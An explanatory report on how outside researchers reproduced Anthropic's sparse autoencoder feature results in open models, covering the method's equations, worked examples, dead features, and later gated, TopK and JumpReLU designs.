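# Independent reproduction of Anthropic's sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing results

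## What did Anthropic report about features, and what counts as reproducing it?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. It learns to do this through training, which produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that no one can read as instructions. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside such a network. Between 2023 and 2025, the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a series of reports on its own website. The 2023 and 2024 reports described a way to split a model's internal activity into parts that a person can recognise, which the team calls features. The 2025 reports added circuit tracing, a method for following the steps behind an answer from feature to feature. Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers who wanted to check the results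 had to repeat the work on models that anyone can download.

### Neurons and superposition

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude, like most current language models, is a transformer, a network of stacked layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Anthropic's team took activations from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer and the residual stream. The MLP layer is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately through a set of neurons, each of which outputs a single number. The residual stream is the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to.

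Researchers can seldom read a language model by labelling its neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one recognisable concept is called monosemantic.

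The team explains polysemantic neurons by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do so if each concept has its own direction in activation space, meaning its own mixture of neuron values. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, the activation for one concept also looks a little as if several others were present, which is called interference. If concepts are rare, they seldom occur together, and a simple nonlinear step can filter out the small false signals.

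*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that superposition can happen in very small networks. The researchers trained the networks to compress five artificial concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were always present, the networks kept only the two most important. As the concepts became rarer, the networks represented more than two, in directions no longer at right angles to each other. Superposition remained a hypothesis for real language models, so a method that assumed it would have to be judged by what it found.

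### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It has to rebuild each activation from a few active features out of a large stock. In the 2023 version the first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here W_e is a table of weights with one row per feature, b_d and b_e are fixed offsets learned in training, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Most features therefore come out at exactly zero on most tokens. The second half, the decoder, adds the active features back together:

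x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in activation space, scaled to length one. Together the features of one SAE make up its dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

loss = (squared error between x and x̂, averaged over the entries of x) + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. In the trained autoencoder, L0 is the average number of features active on a token, and a dead feature is one that never activates on a large sample of text.

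An example with two neurons and three concepts shows what each part does. Suppose the model stores the concepts along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and neuron values can be negative, like values in the residual stream. The SAE uses these three directions as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns, its offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1.

A token that carries the first concept at strength 2 has the activation (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, 0 and −1.2, and ReLU leaves f = (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (2, 0), the error is zero and the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A token that carries the third concept at strength 5 has the activation (−3, −4), and the encoder returns f = (0, 0, 5), again with no error, and a penalty of 0.5. The first neuron is nonzero on both tokens, so its value alone does not identify the concept, but the active feature does.

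The penalty matters because three directions in a plane allow many exact answers. The activation (2, 0) also equals 5 times the first direction plus 4 times the second plus 5 times the third. This combination has no error either, but its penalty is 0.1 × 14 = 1.4, seven times as much, so training avoids it. The penalty also makes a slightly wrong answer score better than the exact one. If the SAE gives 1.9 instead of 2, the averaged squared error rises to 0.005 but the penalty falls to 0.19, for a total of 0.195, which is lower than 0.2. An L1 penalty therefore favors strengths that are slightly too low, a fault known as shrinkage.

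Now let the first and third concepts occur together, at strengths 2 and 5. The activation is (−1, −4). The encoder returns f = (0, 0, 3.8), missing the first concept. The reconstruction is (−2.28, −3.04), the averaged squared error is 1.28, the penalty is 0.38 and the loss is 1.66. The true strengths would give a loss of 0.7, but this encoder has only one linear step and one ReLU to find them. Bricken and colleagues accepted this limitation deliberately because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

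In a real model, unlike the toy case, nobody supplies the concepts beforehand. The autoencoder is trained only on activations and produces a numbered list of directions without names. A person or another language model then looks at the text on which a feature fires and proposes a label. Much of the later argument over these results is about this labeling.

### The one-layer model of 2023

In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the simplest transformer that has an MLP layer. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, then trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from its MLP layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and the team set aside another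 292 that fired less than once in a million tokens and behaved oddly.

In a one-layer model, a feature acts almost directly on the prediction of the next token, so the team could read off which tokens each feature makes more likely. These effects play no part in training the SAE, so they could serve as an independent check on a label based only on the text where the feature fires.

Their fullest example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script is easy to test for because its characters occupy known Unicode ranges, so the team could score every token by how likely it was to belong to Arabic text. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. These figures measure specificity, meaning how often the concept is present when the feature fires.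 Sensitivity, meaning how often the feature fires when the concept is present, was weaker. The feature did not fire on several instances of the Arabic definite article, where a second Arabic feature fired instead. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic-script score was 0.74.

The team also set the Arabic feature to zero on Arabic text, and the model predicted the Arabic tokens less well. They then held features at a high value while the model wrote, and the text matched the features' labels. No single neuron was equivalent to the Arabic feature. The neuron whose activity followed it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

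The authors said they had picked this feature, and three others for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), because they were easy to test. To assess typical features, they relied on ratings. One author scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons, on a scale that ran to 14, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The samples included weak activations as well as strong ones, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning if one sees only its strongest activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The gap is very wide, but it rests on the ratings of one person from the team that built the method.

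To cover more features, the team had Claude read examples of text on which a feature fired, write an explanation, and use it to predict the feature's activity on new text. Claude did this better for features than for neurons. In a second test, it used the same explanations to pick out the tokens that a feature makes more likely, and averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. A control experiment weakens the first result. When the team randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model, the median feature scored higher on activity prediction than the median feature of the real model. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on only one particular token, which makes them trivial to explain. The real model's features scored higher on the output token test and with the human rater.

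Readable features do not necessarily account for much of the model. Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. Anthropic advised treating these numbers with considerable caution, partly because the baseline is a model with its MLP layer switched off entirely, which is easy to beat.

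### Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024

A one-layer model can barely write a sentence, and the obvious worry was that the method would fail on anything larger. On May 21, 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's middle-sized model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They moved from the MLP layer to the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They also changed the loss slightly. Decoder directions no longer had to have length one, and the penalty multiplied each feature's strength by the length of its direction, which prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by using small strengths and long directions.

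The team trained three dictionaries of different sizes. In larger dictionaries, broad features split into several narrower ones, which the team calls feature splitting. The share of dead features also rose steeply with dictionary size.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11 |

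Of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary, only about 12 million ever fired on a sample of ten million tokens. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features do not describe the remaining third or so.

The features were much richer than those of the small model. The team found features for famous people, countries, and positions in a list. One fired on bugs in code, such as division by zero, invalid input, and a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Another fired on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. Many features responded to the same concept in different languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the team had trained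 the SAEs only on text. The team also reported features for deception, sycophancy, bias, power-seeking and dangerous content.

As in 2023, the team supported its labels with interventions. It steered the model by changing a feature's strength while the model ran. In the best-known case, strongly raising a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge led Claude to describe itself as the bridge. Raising the code-error feature made the model produce an error message for correct code. To measure specificity, the team asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate from 0 to 3 how well a feature's label fitted text that activated the feature. Strong activations of the four features chosen as examples scored high, and random features scored better than random neurons. The features also did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation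 above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

Several of the many caveats that Templeton and colleagues gave affect what outsiders could confirm. They had no reliable measure of sensitivity and no objective standard of success, since the loss that an SAE minimises is only a proxy for interpretability. Claude could name every London borough, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them, and they thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set. They estimated that finding all the features would take more computing power than training the model had. They described one of their most striking demonstrations as "somewhat cherry-picked". In it, features for Kobe Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers contribute to the answer "Sacramento" when the prompt asks for the capital of the state where Bryant played. They also wrote that the work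 did not show any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful, and that a feature for deception does not mean that the model deceives.

### Re-running and reproducing

For the one-layer study, Anthropic used public training text instead of its own data so that others could repeat the work. The appendices give the architecture, the loss and the training recipe, including the schedule for reviving dead features. An online browser shows the features of 90 dictionaries, with the text on which each feature fires. The report mentions no release of the transformer or SAE weights.

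For Claude 3 Sonnet, the team again published the equations, the dictionary sizes and pages of example text for individual features. They withheld the model's size, left the units off some plots and showed text split by a simplified tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. They gave safety and commercial secrecy as the reasons. Anthropic has not released the weights of this or any other Claude model.

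Outsiders could not do the most direct kind of check, a re-run, on Sonnet's features because they had neither Sonnet nor its dictionaries. A re-run repeats a study on the same model with the same trained tools. It can expose a bug in the code or a set of examples that make the method look better than it is. It also allows new tests of the reported features, such as whether the deception feature fires on ordinary jokes or whether the steering works on a hundred prompts that nobody selected. Outsiders could come closer with the one-layer model, since anyone with modest computing power can train a similar transformer on the same public text. Even then the weights would differ, and the Arabic feature, number 3,450, would not appear under that number.

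Outsiders could reproduce the work on an open model by applying the published method to a different network, whose weights are public, and seeing whether the same kind of result appeared. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and explicitly assumed that their findings were indicative of Anthropic's results. This assumption is called universality, the idea that different models learn similar features. In its strong form, all models converge on the same basic units of computation. Ronge and colleagues adopt the weak form, in which features depend on the task, the data and the architecture, and models under similar constraints learn similar features.

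Anthropic had some evidence for universality, mainly from comparing two one-layer models that differed only in their random seed. Bricken and colleagues called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. They added that some of their features, such as the one for base64, resembled units already reported in other networks. This evidence doesn't establish that Sonnet's features would also appear in an open model with different training data and a different architecture.

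If an open model yields no clean feature for a concept that Sonnet had, the original claim may have been too strong, but the open model may also lack the concept, or the dictionary may be too small. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary tends to include a concept only if it is common enough in the training text, and that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens requires something like a billion live features. Given these results, we should expect a dictionary of some tens of thousands of features to lack rare ones.

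A successful reproduction in an open model supports the method but leaves open whether any particular feature in Sonnet deserved its label. Researchers can properly test only the general claims in an open model. Ronge and colleagues reduce these to two, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that one can steer a model with them. A third is the comparison the 2023 study relied on most, that a typical feature is easier to understand than a typical neuron. The 81% figure for Arabic script describes one feature in one dictionary, so nobody should expect to reproduce it. But in any model trained on enough text in a given script, it is reasonable to look for a feature that fires mostly on that script and whose removal makes the model worse at predicting it.

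## Did outsiders find the same kind of features in small models?

Researchers outside Anthropic were already training sparse autoencoders on language models when the company published its one-layer study in October 2023, and the study drew on their work. Others repeated the study over the following months, all on small open models, and several needed only one GPU.

### The work before Anthropic's report

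The outside work began at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge (2022) generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, so that they could check whether an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered those features. It did, which went against some of their expectations because the method is extremely simple. Activations from a language model gave substantially different results. In early 2023 they tried a tiny model with six layers and a residual stream of only 16 numbers, and they reported in *Minor sparse coding update* that the results looked much more like those from the artificial data.

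Conjecture kept its code private, so Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith rewrote the experiment on artificial data, reproduced the results and published their version. Robert Huben also repeated part of the work, as did Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's report.

In *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM*, Logan Riggs Smith (2023) moved on to Pythia-70M, an open model from the research group EleutherAI with six layers and 70 million weights. Smith trained two dictionaries on the 2,048 neurons of one MLP layer and compared them, reasoning that a direction found in both was unlikely to be an accident. Smith estimated that there were more than 600 real features. Most of the directions that had no match in the other dictionary were dead. The feature Smith studied most closely fired on the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language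 for mathematics. It fired only weakly on a dollar sign in a sum of money, and its activity dropped when Smith put the word "sold" in front of the sign. Removing the feature seemed to change the model's predictions only for LaTeX text. By one measure it drew on about 60 neurons, so it did not correspond to a single neuron.

Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one approach among several. They noted that some of their features, such as detectors for German and title case, resembled ones Smith had found. Their one-layer model could not show that their results would generalise, so they cited the outsiders' work on deeper models as a reason to think they would.

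### Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023

Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Sharkey then joined Aidan Ewart to write a full paper, which came out a few weeks before Anthropic's. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and on Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. Robert Huben (2023), in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, later set the two methods side by side and described the coincidence as a form of replication. The main differences were these:

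| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied (one set used for both) | Separate |
| Dictionary size, relative to the activation | 0.5 to 8 times, 2 in the main comparison | 1 to 256 times, 8 in the main analysis |
| Training data for the autoencoder | About 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
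| Dead features | Left alone | Restarted during training |
| Scoring | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | One human rater, then Claude |
| Compared with | Single dimensions, random directions, two standard statistical methods | Neurons, a model with shuffled weights |

With tied weights, the encoder detects a feature using the same direction that the decoder adds back. The two-neuron example in the previous section worked this way, and its encoder missed the first concept when it occurred together with the third. Separate weights can fix this. If the encoder row for the first concept becomes (1, −0.75) and the row for the third becomes (0, −1.25), the activation (−1, −4) gives the right strengths, 2 and 5, without changing the decoder. But tilting the first row this way makes the first concept come out too weak whenever the second is present. Bricken and colleagues found tilts of this kind in their trained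 autoencoders, between features with similar directions. Cunningham and colleagues kept the weights tied partly to save memory and partly to make clear which direction was the feature. They found that tying the weights caused no loss of performance on the residual stream but some on MLP activations.

They scored features much as Anthropic did using Claude. GPT-4 described each feature from five passages on which it fired strongly, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activation on ten more, half strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, SAE features scored far higher on average than any of the alternatives. These included principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks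 for directions that are statistically independent of each other. The advantage shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in the fifth of the six layers, and in the last layer the SAE features were barely better than the rest. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring method might be partly responsible, since late features can often be understood only by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

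The scores were modest in absolute terms. The paper lists the first five features of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, so they are a small but unselected sample. They scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The two best have simple descriptions, one about the letter W and the other mostly about the number 5.

The evidence that features affect the model's output is stronger. One feature fired mostly on apostrophes, and when the researchers removed it, the model's prediction of "s", which often follows an apostrophe, fell the most. The feature didn't fire on every apostrophe, and other features covered contractions such as "we'll" and "don't". Similarly, in Anthropic's model, a second Arabic feature covered cases the first one missed.

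They also tested whether a few features could account for a whole behavior. In a sentence where Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives someone a snack, the model should predict "Bob" as the recipient. The researchers ran Pythia-410M on the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, recorded the feature strengths at one layer, and copied them into the run on the original sentence, a few features at a time. They needed fewer SAE features than PCA components to bring the predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage over PCA.

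These dictionaries missed much of the model's information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This means the model's uncertainty about the next token went from the equivalent of choosing among 25 equally likely tokens to choosing among 40. On MLP layers, the setting closest to Anthropic's, they found many features that were easier to interpret than neurons, but a large number of features were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might fire often enough to be scored.

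### Nanda's replication of the one-layer study

The closest replication of Anthropic's experiment was published alongside it. Anthropic's team had discussed its early results with several outside researchers and invited them to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda, trained an autoencoder on a public one-layer model called gelu-1l and released the weights and code (*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, 2023). The model has 2,048 neurons, four times as many as Anthropic's, and was trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. Nanda's dictionary had 16,384 features, eight per neuron, as in Anthropic's main dictionary. Training it on 2 billion tokens took about 12 hours.

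Nanda concluded that the core results seemed to replicate. When the reconstruction replaced the MLP activations, the model kept 92% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, compared with 79% for Anthropic's main dictionary. Nanda also found that replacing every activation with the average one, which removes all information about the text, still keeps 25%. If that 25% is counted as zero, the 92% becomes about 89%.

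Nanda judged six of the first eight features that fired reasonably often to be interpretable. One responded to headlines in title case, and another fired on phrases like "and I" and made "'ll" more likely as the next token. If the eight are treated as a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of interpretable features in the dictionary is 35% to 97%. That rules out interpretable features being rare, but it is consistent with either half or nearly all features being interpretable. Nanda did not rate the features blind or rate neurons for comparison.

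Nanda measured more precisely whether features coincide with neurons. For each feature outside the rare group, Nanda squared the decoder weights and calculated how much of the total came from the largest ones. A single neuron dominated in about 4% of features, and a group of two to ten did in another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. This supports Anthropic's statement that its features couldn't be seen by looking at single neurons, and it surprised Nanda, who had expected many features to be concentrated in a few neurons. Nanda couldn't rule out that the true features are more concentrated and that the autoencoder adds noise to them. In the same dictionary, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5, where 1 would mean they were identical, which supports using separate weights for the encoder and decoder.

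### Features that almost never fire

The largest discrepancy was in the number of features that did almost nothing. About 60% of Nanda's features fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000, and they looked meaningless. In Anthropic's main dictionary, 4% of features were dead and 7% were very rare, but Anthropic's cut-off for very rare was 1 token in a million. Most of Nanda's rare features fired on between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens, so they would not have counted as very rare by Anthropic's cut-off. Even so, most of Nanda's dictionary was wasted, since removing the rare features lowered the 92% only to 91%. The other 40%, about 6,500 features, still outnumbered the neurons by three to one.

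Nanda suspected resampling, the method of restarting inactive features. At four points in training, Anthropic's team looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They picked inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, pointed each inactive feature at one of them, and set its encoder weights to a fifth of the usual size so that it would fire only weakly at first. Nanda instead gave inactive features new random weights every 120 million tokens. A random direction seldom matches anything useful in the data, so many of these features probably failed again. Late in training, the rare features also began firing too often for Nanda's code to reset them.

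Bricken and colleagues compared their procedure with random restarts and found that theirs worked better, but gave no figures. They also found that longer training eliminated more of the rare features, and they trained on four times as many tokens as Nanda. Nanda also found a bug that let the lengths of the decoder directions drift from one, which might have affected other results. The simpler resampling is a likely cause of the discrepancy, but nobody tested this by changing the resampling alone.

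Almost all the rare features also had nearly the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions had little in common. Over 97% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. A second autoencoder with a different random seed produced the same shared encoder direction, so Nanda guessed that it reflected something real about the model. When he trained another autoencoder and barred it from using that direction, a new group of rare features formed around a different one.

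A commenter on the post suggested that these features were dying. A feature that never helps the reconstruction receives only pressure to stop firing, and many features under the same pressure could end up staying silent in the same way. Four months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offered a similar but more detailed explanation. Some neurons in the model are only weakly active over the whole dataset. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset from each activation before encoding it, so the encoder receives nearly the same value from such a neuron on every token. If that value is −0.3, an encoder weight of 2 on this neuron adds −0.6 to the feature's input every time, which makes the feature less likely to fire. Training pushes useless features to use all such neurons this way and to drop their weights on the others, so their directions converge.

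This would also explain why the direction persisted when the seed changed, because the weakly active neurons belong to the language model and stay the same. Nanda was right that the direction came from the model, but it carried no hidden concept. Anthropic presented the explanation as preliminary, with some confirmation on larger models. It concluded that the underlying problem was an L1 penalty that kills features before they reach a useful direction.

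### Public dictionaries for Pythia and GPT-2

*Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (Marks and Mueller, December 2023) released autoencoders for all six MLP layers of Pythia-70M, along with their training code. Marks and Mueller followed Anthropic's recipe closely, including its resampling procedure, but used the output of each MLP layer instead of its neurons. One set of dictionaries had 8,192 features each. The other had 32,768 features each and a sparsity penalty three times as strong, and only 12% to 23% of its features were alive. Resampling alone evidently did not keep most features alive when the dictionary was large and the penalty high.

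Marks and Mueller described the dictionaries as decent but not amazing. By the usual statistics the smaller ones looked better, yet the two thought, with some hesitation, that the larger ones had more interpretable features. They suspected that the smaller dictionaries relied on features that fire very often, mean nothing recognisable and help a great deal with reconstruction. Marks tested this on the fourth layer by deleting the 2,041 features that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens:

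| Dictionary for the fourth layer | Features active per token (L0) | MLP contribution preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 features | 175 | 90.2% |
| The same, without the 2,041 most frequent | Just under 40 | 77.9% |
| 32,768 features, stronger penalty | 40 | 76.5% |

With the frequent features gone, the dictionary that had looked better performed about as well as the other one. So a high score for preserved prediction can come partly from features that nobody can interpret. Marks picked four of the remaining features, each with a different frequency. One fired on the line break that ends the "field of the invention" section in patent applications, another on "is" in "this is", and a third on the last piece of long file and variable names. The most frequent one looked polysemantic, firing on LaTeX terms, parts of web addresses and other text.

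Two months later, Joseph Bloom published twelve dictionaries for GPT-2 Small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). GPT-2 Small is a 12-layer OpenAI model that interpretability researchers had already studied extensively. Each dictionary had about 25,000 features and was trained on 300 million tokens. On average, between 12 and 71 features were active per token, depending on the layer, and the reconstructions captured 91% to 99% of the variance. Replacing the model's activations with these reconstructions raised its loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, or its perplexity from about 27 to between 28 and 36. This increase is smaller than the one from 25 to 40 in Pythia-70M, although the models and texts differ. Bloom's examples included a feature that made the first names of presidents more likely and one that fired on thanks and apologies.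 He called them anecdotal and had not yet analysed the dictionaries extensively.

From the fifth layer on, almost none of Bloom's features were dead. Bloom at first credited ghost gradients, a technique from Anthropic that adds a term to the loss to push dead features toward what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Within a day of the release, a reader found an error in the code. The technique uses exp(z), where z is a dead feature's encoder output, but Bloom's code computed exp(ReLU(z)). Because z is negative for a dead feature, ReLU(z) is zero and the result is always 1. Small changes to the encoder weights don't affect that result, so training doesn't move them toward making the feature fire.

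Bloom ran further experiments and reported that the dictionaries were still quite good but the explanation had been wrong. The later layers had few dead features because Bloom had halved the dictionary size at about the same time. Anthropic's own ghost gradients had a bug that treated every feature as dead at the start of training, and the training loss got worse when Anthropic fixed it. In early 2024, neither Bloom nor Anthropic understood very well why their training methods worked.

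### The Arabic feature

Anthropic's most thorough evidence concerned a single feature for Arabic script, and there is little published evidence on whether outsiders found a counterpart. *Interpretable Analysis of Features Found in Open-source Sparse Autoencoder (partial replication)*, a later student project, retells Anthropic's Arabic analysis and then applies the same criteria to a public autoencoder for a one-layer model. It describes four features, which respond to full stops and to the Python keywords "for", "else" and "import". The "import" feature raised the probability of library names such as numpy and pandas, as expected from its label, but the "else" feature promoted tokens that don't usually follow "else". The project looked for features using three prompts, about grammar, countries and code. It reports no search for an Arabic feature, though failing to find one would have proved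 little because the model was trained on English text and Python.

Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature of many public dictionaries, lists some candidates for an Arabic script feature. It labels one feature in Bloom's dictionary for the start of GPT-2 Small "words related to the Arabic language", which describes a topic rather than a script. A feature in a later dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B is a closer match, with the label "various forms of the Arabic script". Language models wrote both labels from examples of text. None of the small-model studies applied Anthropic's tests of specificity and effect on predictions to such a candidate.

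### Which of the 2023 claims hold up

The small-model studies confirm that the method can find recognisable features with sensible effects on the output in models that Anthropic did not train. Anthropic's team gave Nanda advice on training, and Cunningham later wrote about dictionary learning with Anthropic's researchers, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) show. But the researchers trained their own dictionaries on other models, so a lucky training run at Anthropic cannot explain what they found. Nanda's weight measurements and Smith's dollar-sign feature also support the claim that such features are usually spread over many neurons.

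The claim that a typical feature is much easier to understand than a typical neuron has weaker support. Cunningham and colleagues found that features had an advantage over neurons in MLP layers, but they measured it with automated scores. Such scores can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that SAE quality metrics are broadly similar for trained and random transformers. None of the outside studies repeated Anthropic's blind human rating of features against neurons. In several of them, only a minority of features fired often enough to examine, so any claim about a typical feature applies only to that minority.

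## How was the method carried over to larger open models?

The small-model studies ran into two faults in the 2023 recipe. The L1 penalty pushed feature strengths too low, and large dictionaries contained many features that never fired. In 2024, teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI changed the autoencoder to fix both. OpenAI then trained a dictionary of 16 million features, and several groups published pretrained SAEs for open models with up to 35 billion parameters.

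### Why the L1 penalty shrinks feature strengths

In the two-neuron example of the first section, the true strength was 2, but an answer of 1.9 had a lower loss. In fact 1.9 is the best possible answer under that loss. If the true strength is s and the SAE gives f, the loss is

(s − f)²/2 + λf

and it is smallest at f = s − λ, which is 1.9 when λ is 0.1. The penalty takes the same amount off every strength here, so a feature at 5 loses 2% and a feature at 0.2 loses half. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, but it also shrinks the remaining ones more.

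Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind pointed out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the encoder both decides which features are active and estimates how strong they are. A penalty is needed for the first task, but it only makes the strength estimates worse. In their gated SAE, a gate therefore switches each feature on or off, a separate calculation sets its strength, and the penalty applies only to the gate. Both calculations use the same directions, so the design adds only two numbers per feature, although each training step takes up to 50% more computation.

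The team compared gated and ordinary SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and gelu-1l, the one-layer model Nanda had used. On gelu-1l and Pythia, ordinary SAEs produced reconstructions that were systematically too small, a problem the gated SAEs avoided. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. Members of the team and their colleagues then rated 342 features without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters saw no neurons, so the study did not repeat Anthropic's comparison of features with neurons.

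### TopK and JumpReLU

Two simpler designs soon followed. Let z be the encoder's output for a feature before any nonlinear step. The designs replace ReLU with one of these rules:

TopK(z) = z if z is among the k largest outputs for that token, otherwise 0

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above the feature's threshold θ, otherwise 0

A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty, because k fixes the number of active features. A JumpReLU SAE has a penalty of λ times the number of active features, regardless of how strong they are. Neither design pushes feature strengths too low.

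Suppose five features have the outputs in the first row below, and the fourth feature's concept is absent, so its output of 0.1 is only interference.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| ReLU | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| ReLU, offsets lowered by 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
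| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Plain ReLU lets the false activation of 0.1 through. Lowering the offsets removes it but makes each of the three real features 0.5 too weak. JumpReLU removes it without changing the real features. TopK also preserves the strengths of the features it keeps, but it drops the third real feature because it allows exactly two per token, however many concepts the text contains.

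Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. The thresholds are hard to train because moving one slightly changes nothing on most tokens. But averaged over many tokens, a higher threshold makes a feature fire less often, and the team estimated this effect from the outputs very close to the threshold. A gated SAE with shared directions is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion weights, JumpReLU SAEs gave better reconstructions than gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as good as those of TopK SAEs. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both produced more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and the JumpReLU ones were harder to interpret. Such features were rare, with fewer than 80 in a dictionary of 131,072.

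### OpenAI's scaling study

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released in 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. They trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Like the Sonnet model that Anthropic studied, GPT-4 is a large commercial model whose weights are not public.

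Only 7% of the features were dead, compared with about 65% of Anthropic's 34 million, by the same definition. The researchers credit this to starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to predict whatever the reconstruction missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had replicated ghost gradients, Anthropic's early 2024 remedy for dead features, and found that they worked worse than resampling until the team scaled the extra loss term by the share of features that were dead.

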